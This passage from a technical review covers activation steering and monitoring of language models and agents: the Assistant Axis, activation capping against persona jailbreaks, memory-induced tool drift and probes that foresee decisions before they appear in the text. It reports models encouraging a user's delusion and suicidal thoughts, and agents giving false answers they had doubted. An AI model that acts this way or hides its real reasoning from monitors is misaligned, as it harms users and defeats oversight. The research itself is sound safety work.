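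All three methods restored honesty and compassion throughout the conversations. The main difference was in repetition, which the researchers measured in three ways:

- Sentence reuse is the share of sentences whose meaning closely matches a sentence from an earlier turn (a cosine similarity above 0.8).
- Repetition across turns is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that also occur in earlier turns.
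- Repetition within a reply is the share of its four-word sequences that it repeats.

Sentence reuse and repetition across turns rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so they should be compared with an unsteered baseline. In the honesty test, the reflection method stayed close to that baseline. The fixed vector produced the most repetition in both tests, and the target method was in between. In the compassion test, repetition within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under the fixed vector, and coherence declined.

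These results support steering only when needed, but the three methods weren't equally strong. In single replies, the reflection method raised honesty to only 62, compared with 75 for the fixed vector and 77 for the target method. Some of its advantage may come from this weaker intervention. A fairer comparison would first adjust the strengths until all three methods produced the same level of honesty.

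An always-on controller also must not disrupt ordinary conversation. Under honesty steering, the target method lowered the score on the knowledge test MMLU from 82.2 to 65.8, because many neutral tokens in Llama fall below the honesty boundary. With the reflection method, the score fell to 78.9, because that method barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

### The direction of the default persona

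Often the aim of steering is to keep a model's character stable during a conversation rather than to change it. The controller then needs a measure of how far the model has drifted from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from lawyer and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each role's remaining replies to get a vector for that role. They did the same for the model's default persona, the helpful Assistant that it learns to play after its initial training on text.

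Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the evaluator and consultant end. The ordering of roles along this direction correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the leading direction was above 0.71 in every model.

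Steering along the axis changed the models' behavior. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. When steered away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that relied on a harmful persona.

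To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The projection stayed within the Assistant's range in coding and writing conversations, but fell steadily in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

Much of the model's drift seems to follow the user's messages rather than build up with each turn. A regression on the text of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information, then returned to the Assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. In control terms, the user's messages act as a persistent disturbance, and at least some of their effect goes away when the messages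 change.

A low projection weakly predicts harmful replies. In a separate test, the model played a role in the first turn and received a harmful request in the second. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. The projection measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, but it doesn't distinguish harmless characters from dangerous ones. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

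### Capping the projection

Activation capping leaves the activation alone while its projection is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise raises it to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activation can be. The push has the same form as LiSeCo's, with $\tau$ as the boundary.

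The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in a sample of 912,000 replies, which was also about the average for the default Assistant. (The Assistant is at the high end of the axis by construction, so the percentile presumably counts down from that end.) Because the threshold is near the average, many normal replies will fall slightly below it, so capping probably makes small pushes often, as well as intervening in the rare cases of extreme drift.

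Capping was useful only when applied at several layers together. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, these settings cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

A 60% cut still leaves many harmful replies. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The same questions without a jailbreak produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests they report, so capping may work somewhat less well on new jailbreaks.

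The jailbreak test covers single replies, and the evidence on long conversations is a handful of case studies. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model answered more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another, a user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. The uncapped model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognized the distress and suggested reaching out to others.

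For these comparisons, Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages from the uncapped conversation word for word. This keeps the input constant, so any difference in the replies comes from capping. But the replayed user can't react to the capped model. A real person who got a cautious answer in the third turn might calm down, argue harder or leave. The replay therefore tests the model's response to a fixed sequence of disturbances, whereas in a real conversation each disturbance depends partly on the model's last reply. Running capped and uncapped models many times each against simulated users who respond to each reply would also test how the model and user influence each other.

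## Steering agents that use tools and act over many steps

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a web search or a code editor, reading the results and choosing its next action. One task can take more than 200 turns. Tool results enter the agent's state from outside, as a user's messages do in a chat, but the agent's own actions determine which results come back. A push that changes one search query therefore also changes which disturbances reach the controller later.

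An agent can also take actions that later steering cannot undo, such as deleting a database or publishing private code, so a controller that waits for a visible error may act too late. Success or failure is often clear only at the end of the run, so a single pass or fail has to serve as feedback on a hundred steering decisions, most of which may have made no difference.

### The same push in chat and in an agent

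Researchers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) tested whether that choice carries over to agents. Each test item presented the same information in two forms, as a plain chat request and as a ReAct episode, in which the model alternates between reasoning in writing, calling tools and reading the results. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector served as controls. The software recomputed the whole transcript at every turn so that cached keys and values from earlier steered turns could not strengthen the steering.

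In three model families, the steering direction reached the late layers of the agent at 0.83 to 1.16 times its strength in chat, but its effect on behavior varied far more. In tests on refusal, the effect in the agent ranged from less than half to twice the effect in chat, depending on the model. Two separate measurements traced this change to the ReAct format, before any tool result had come in, which is evidence against the idea that long tool results dilute the steering.

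The July study treated the ratio of the two effects as a constant for each model, although it had measured each ratio at one strength. Pinto's follow-up paper, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole dose-response curves and found that the ratio depends on the strength. A small example shows why. Suppose that the effect at strength $s$ is

$$\frac{s^4}{s^4+m^4}$$

where $m$ is the strength that gives half of the full effect, and that $m$ is 10 in chat and 6 in the agent. At a strength of 4, the effect in the agent is 6.6 times the effect in chat. At 8 it is 2.6 times as large, and at 20 the two are nearly equal. In the real data, the ratio for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 2.0 to 0.9 as the strength increased, while the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.07 to 1.1. All five pairs of curves that Pinto could score had a ratio above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

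Pinto therefore compares the strengths that give half of the full effect. The table shows them for steering that adds the target behavior.

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

A steering vector moved from chat to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would need only about five eighths of the strength, and keeping the old strength could take the agent outside the range where steering works. In OLMo 2 7B, which Pinto excluded from the main result, the effect in the agent was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve placed the strength needed for half the effect beyond this collapse. It therefore suggested that the agent needed much stronger steering than chat,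 while the raw data suggested that it needed less.

The tools in these tests returned fixed dummy results, so the agents faced milder disturbances than they would in real work. Deployed agents also normally keep their cache between turns, so any build-up from earlier pushes would add to the shifts in the table. Pinto planned to edit the ReAct format to see whether the halfway point moves, but did not run the experiment, so the format is the likely cause but unproven.

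### Keeping a coding agent in its normal range

Instead of transferring a vector from chat, one can compute it from an agent's own steps. Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, did this for two faults that coding agents often develop in long runs. An agent that overthinks keeps reasoning about information it already has. An agent that overacts keeps calling tools without using the latest results or gathering new evidence. The method has four steps:

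1. Label the steps of recorded runs as overthinking, overacting or calibrated, meaning free of both faults.
2. Find two directions in the activations, called drift axes, that point from calibrated steps toward each fault. Projections onto these axes separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.9.
3. During a new run, project the activation at each step onto both axes.
4. Pull activations that have drifted too far back toward the calibrated range.

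Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method and give formulas for its last step. They describe each activation by two coordinates $z$, one per axis, measured in standard deviations from the average of a calibration set. The "cap" version limits both coordinates to a band of half-width $k$, and the "gate" version moves them by a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance to the band:

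$$\tilde z_{\text{cap}} = \mathrm{clip}(z, -k, k), \qquad \tilde z_{\text{gate}} = z + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathrm{clip}(z,-k,k) - z\bigr)$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and a step scores 2.6 for overthinking and 0.4 for overacting. The cap lowers the overthinking score to 2.0 and leaves the overacting score unchanged. The gate lowers the overthinking score to 2.3 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 1.7 with $\lambda = 1.5$, the setting that Sui and colleagues found best for the gate. Both versions also raise any score below $-k$, so they correct steps that show unusually little overthinking.

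The controller makes corrections more often when the band is narrower. If the two coordinates followed independent bell curves, it would make a correction at about 9% of steps with a band of 2 standard deviations, and at about 53% with a band of 1.

Sui and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real bugs in software projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) and CLAW-Eval. Averaged over these benchmarks, the share of solved tasks rose by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 4.8 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The agents also needed up to 26% fewer steps. The rise in solved tasks is stronger evidence of behavioral control than any shift in a projection, because the push doesn't automatically change whether an agent solves a task.

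### Learning from one result per task

Luan and colleagues suspected that no fixed setting of TACT suits every task. They tested an agent on four tasks at five values of the steering strength $\lambda$. At 1.5, the agent solved a task it failed at every other value, but failed one it solved at 0.25, 0.5 and 2.0. It solved at most two tasks at any single value, but would have solved three with the best value chosen for each task afterward. The researchers ran each combination only once, so this pattern could easily be luck. A real effect of strength probably wouldn't help at 0.5, hurt at 1.0 and 1.5, and help again at 2.0.

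Their method, from November 2026, chooses among eight settings at every turn. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the best of several options has to be found by trying them. Before each turn, the method gives every setting a hint between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the activations would stay in the calibrated band. It then draws a setting at random, with probabilities that depend on the hints and on the results of earlier tasks. When a task ends, the method corrects its estimates by comparing the outcome with the hints, but only if one setting was used throughout the task, because otherwise the outcome can't be attributed to a single setting.

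Luan and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always using the best single setting. Its leading term is

$$\sqrt{KV}, \qquad V = \sum_{b} L_b \sum_{t \in b} \lVert r_t - m_t\rVert_\infty^2$$

up to a constant factor. Here $K$ is the number of settings, $L_b$ is the number of turns in task $b$, and $r_t$ and $m_t$ are the true rewards and the hints for all settings at turn $t$. Better hints reduce $V$ and so make learning cheaper. However, the theorem takes the rewards as fixed in advance, whatever the method chose before. In a real run, a setting that leads the agent to open the right file at turn 5 changes what it can achieve at every later turn, so the guarantee doesn't cover the main difficulty of steering an agent.

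The table compares the method with their own reproduction of TACT, using the cap version and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| TACT with a fixed band | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Bandit without hints, one band per task | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Bandit with hints | 65.0% | 34.8% |

The fixed band gained 7.0 and 4.5 points over no steering, which fits the average gain of 5.8 that Sui and colleagues reported for the same model. The absolute scores don't match as well. TACT's reported score on SWE-bench Verified is 73.3%, but Luan and colleagues worked from the paper because the code was not yet public. The bandit with hints raised those gains to 10.0 and 6.7 points. With the gate version, the bandit scored 63.0% and 32.6%, compared with 57.0% and 30.3% for a fixed setting.

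The advantage over a fixed band is harder to trust than the advantage over no steering. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a difference of 2.2 points is two tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so scores should come in steps of 0.2 points, yet all seven scores that Luan and colleagues report are whole numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 78,000 times. They may have used 100 tasks, in which case the cap version leads by three tasks.

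The method also switches settings less than its description suggests. The proofs imply that hints can change a setting's probability by at most a fifth within a task. If eight settings start out equally likely, each one's probability would stay between 10% and 15% during the first task. On average, at least two thirds of tasks use one setting from start to finish. If the method scores all settings against the same band, the narrowest cap always gets the highest hint or ties for it, because by construction it keeps the activations closest to the center. The hints would then favor strong correction whatever the agent was doing. A control that picks a setting at random for each task would show how much the hints contribute.

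### What a model reports and what it does

TACT computes its axes from what agents did. Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments on risk-taking suggest that this choice matters a great deal. They built steering vectors by nine methods and compared each with random directions. Vectors built from descriptions of traits, including general personality profiles, changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their behavior in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the tasks changed behavior in all 16 tests but affected questionnaire answers no more than random directions did.

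Vectors from instructions for the specific task had a weak effect on both, and much of that effect came from wording. After the researchers removed twelve directions linked to surface cues, mostly words for quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behavior, while vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changes behavior with one that changes self-report. In 91% of combinations, behavior and self-report moved in the same direction. Reversing the self-report vector made them move in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. A model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risk. A controller that relied on a questionnaire to measure the model could reach its target while making the agent's actions worse.

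Vectors for actions may still fail to separate one kind of action from another. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five agent traits and tested them in 1,800 runs. Yap concludes in the subtitle that the vectors amount to one axis of agency, not five traits. If so, a user can't set the five traits independently.

### Memories that act like a steering vector

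Many agents store facts about their users and add them to the prompt in later sessions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that these memories can change unrelated tool calls. In one example, a memory that the user likes to skim novels leads the agent to choose a quick validation instead of a comprehensive one when it merges a large product catalog.

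The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance and tested eight models. With irrelevant but biased memories, 38% to 83% of the critical settings in a tool call changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because a language model had rewritten each scenario over four attempts to maximize drift. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

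Real tools have settings of this kind too. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 public tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but in only 3 of 50 others. In one case, a code repository under health privacy rules changed from private to public, and a later correction could not fully undo the error.

To see how the memories work, the researchers filled in each of Llama 3.3 70B's tool calls up to the critical setting, so the model's next token decided the outcome. They then computed a steering vector from system prompts that told the model to show the bias, such as extreme thrift, or its opposite. The irrelevant memories moved the activations along the same direction as these instructions. Control theorists call a disturbance "matched" if it enters the system through the same channel as the controller's input. In a linear system, an equal and opposite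 input cancels such a disturbance exactly.

Steering against the bias is therefore an obvious remedy to try, but the controller would have to detect which bias is active and whether it applies to the task. A user's preference for saving money is irrelevant when the agent configures a hospital's backups, but highly relevant when it books that user's holiday. Constantly steering against that preference might correct the backup settings but make the booking worse. The gate would have to distinguish between these cases, and Dabas and colleagues found that neither prompts nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solve this problem.

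### When the tools are wrong

Agents learn about the outside world from tool results, which can be false. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. Across 14 models, agents carried plausible false content into their final answers in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for code. Even when a model could answer a question correctly without a tool, false search results changed its answer 56% of the time.

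The agents sometimes showed signs of detecting the problem, but here, too, they did not correct it. They often made more tool calls after false results, and some questioned a result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, before giving the user the false one.

Steering reduced this reliance and improved accuracy in some of the models, but it needed careful tuning to avoid hurting performance. Instructions to verify results worked more consistently, reducing the use of false content for all three tools and mostly preserving accuracy when the tools were right. This difference makes sense because how much the agent should trust a result depends on whether that result is true. Steering with a fixed push toward distrust applies the same push either way and can make the agent reject correct results too, while an instruction to verify can lead it to gather the missing evidence.

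### A robot arm as the sensor

The effect of steering can be measured more directly in robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* steers a robot policy with the PID law, applied over time steps instead of layers. It calculates the error from the arm's actual height or speed, which, unlike a probe's score, changes only if the arm's movement does.

The controller adjusts ten neurons in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its target speed is 30 centimeters per second. A second controller learns its adjustments through reinforcement learning, with a reward for both controlling height or speed and completing the task. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

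| Method | Height | Success when steering height | Speed | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.792 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Strong fixed push | 0.756 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.791 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.787 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

As the paper emphasizes, feedback preserves success on the task while a strong fixed push ruins it, but the arm's height and speed barely changed under either controller. The PID controller closed almost none of the gap between 14 and 30 centimeters per second. The researchers consider average height a poor measure because the arm has to come down to grasp things, so they prefer to measure how far and how long it stays above a threshold. On that measure, the PID controller averages only about 1.5% higher than no steering.

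The strong fixed push even lowered the average height and speed, so these neurons may give little control over the arm in these tasks. If so, no feedback law can overcome that limit. The published gains suggest that the controller's pushes were also weak. If speeds were in centimeters per second, an error of 16 and a proportional gain of 4 would call for a push of 64, far above the controller's limit of 20. The controller would then have stayed at 20, the strength of the fixed push that cut success to 1.9%. Since success stayed at 72.5%, the software probably used larger units, such as meters per second, which would make most of the controller's pushes small.

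On another set of pick-and-place tasks, feedback increased both speed and success. The PID controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimeters per second and the success rate from 40% to 46%. With the learned controller, speed rose to 21.4 centimeters per second and success to 49%. The fixed push reached 25.2 centimeters per second, but success fell to 15%. The learned controller needs separate training for each task, so it can't yet help with new ones.

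### A supervisor that intervenes in words

A controller can also steer an agent through text instead of activations. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second language model to read the agent's goal and its steps so far, and to write a correction when the agent loses track. In one example, the agent's first search identifies the actress the question is about, but the agent spends three more searches on the film. The second model can write an instruction to move on to the next part of the question. It would be impractical to encode such a specific instruction in a steering vector.

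After each new step, the supervisor estimates from a single token, "yes" or "no", how much an intervention could change the outcome. It usually reasons at length and writes a message only if this estimate is high enough. Like conditional steering, this is a gate followed by a controller, and both the measurement and the control input are text.

To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues returned to intermediate points of earlier runs and continued from each point several times with different interventions and several times without any. If two of eight continuations succeed without a message and six of eight succeed with it, the message raises the estimated chance of success at that point from 25% to 75%. These comparisons estimate the value of a single decision, which Luan and colleagues' bandit has to infer from the total for a whole task. However, they require many extra runs, and the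 environment must be reset each time, which is easy for a search task but impossible after a real agent has sent an email.

The tests used seven question-answering benchmarks, scored by word overlap with the reference answer (F1, from 0 to 100). The agent alone scored 42.7. An untrained supervisor raised this by 1.8 points. A trained one, which intervened 0.93 times per task during the run, raised it by 6.7 points to 49.4. With the same kind of training, planning before the run raised the score to about 46, and checking the answer afterward raised it to about 45.

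With more frequent interventions, the gain grew to 17.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the supervisor's own ability to solve the task, because it was a newer and stronger model than the agent. The trained supervisor also improved agents that were not used in its training, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15.8 points and the larger Phi-4's by 5.9.

Frequent intervention can also do harm. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9 to 24. After training, the same arrangement gained 5.3 points and needed 12 turns.

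### What each sensor misses

A supervisor that reads a model's text learns of a decision only when it appears there. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear probe can often detect earlier whether a reasoning model will call a tool, in some cases before the model has written any reasoning. The reasoning may then justify a decision the model has already made, in which case a supervisor would not find the decision's cause in the text.

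Probes on a model's activations can also predict failures. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, probes on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B predicted three steps ahead that a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. Failing runs may be longer, so the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the activations, and the AUC was still at least 0.939. Three steps can be enough to stop an agent before it takes an irreversible action. However, predicting a failure doesn't correct it, and a probe's threshold may need recalibration for each context.

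| Sensor | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Decisions and drift before they appear in the text | Whether a tool result is true; changes in the meaning of a score |
| The visible run | Repeated searches, ignored evidence, contradictions | Decisions that leave no trace in the text; false results that look plausible |
| The outside world | What an action actually did | Anything nobody measures; errors that have not happened yet |

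These weaknesses can occur together, for example when a search tool returns a false result. The agent's activations may look normal because it treats the result as true. A supervisor that reads the same result has no basis for rejecting it unless it has the correct answer or checks another source. Testing the outcome would reveal the error, but perhaps only after the agent has acted on it. If the agent can't undo an action, the check therefore has to happen after the decision but before the tool call, and it has to use evidence that didn't come from the search tool.
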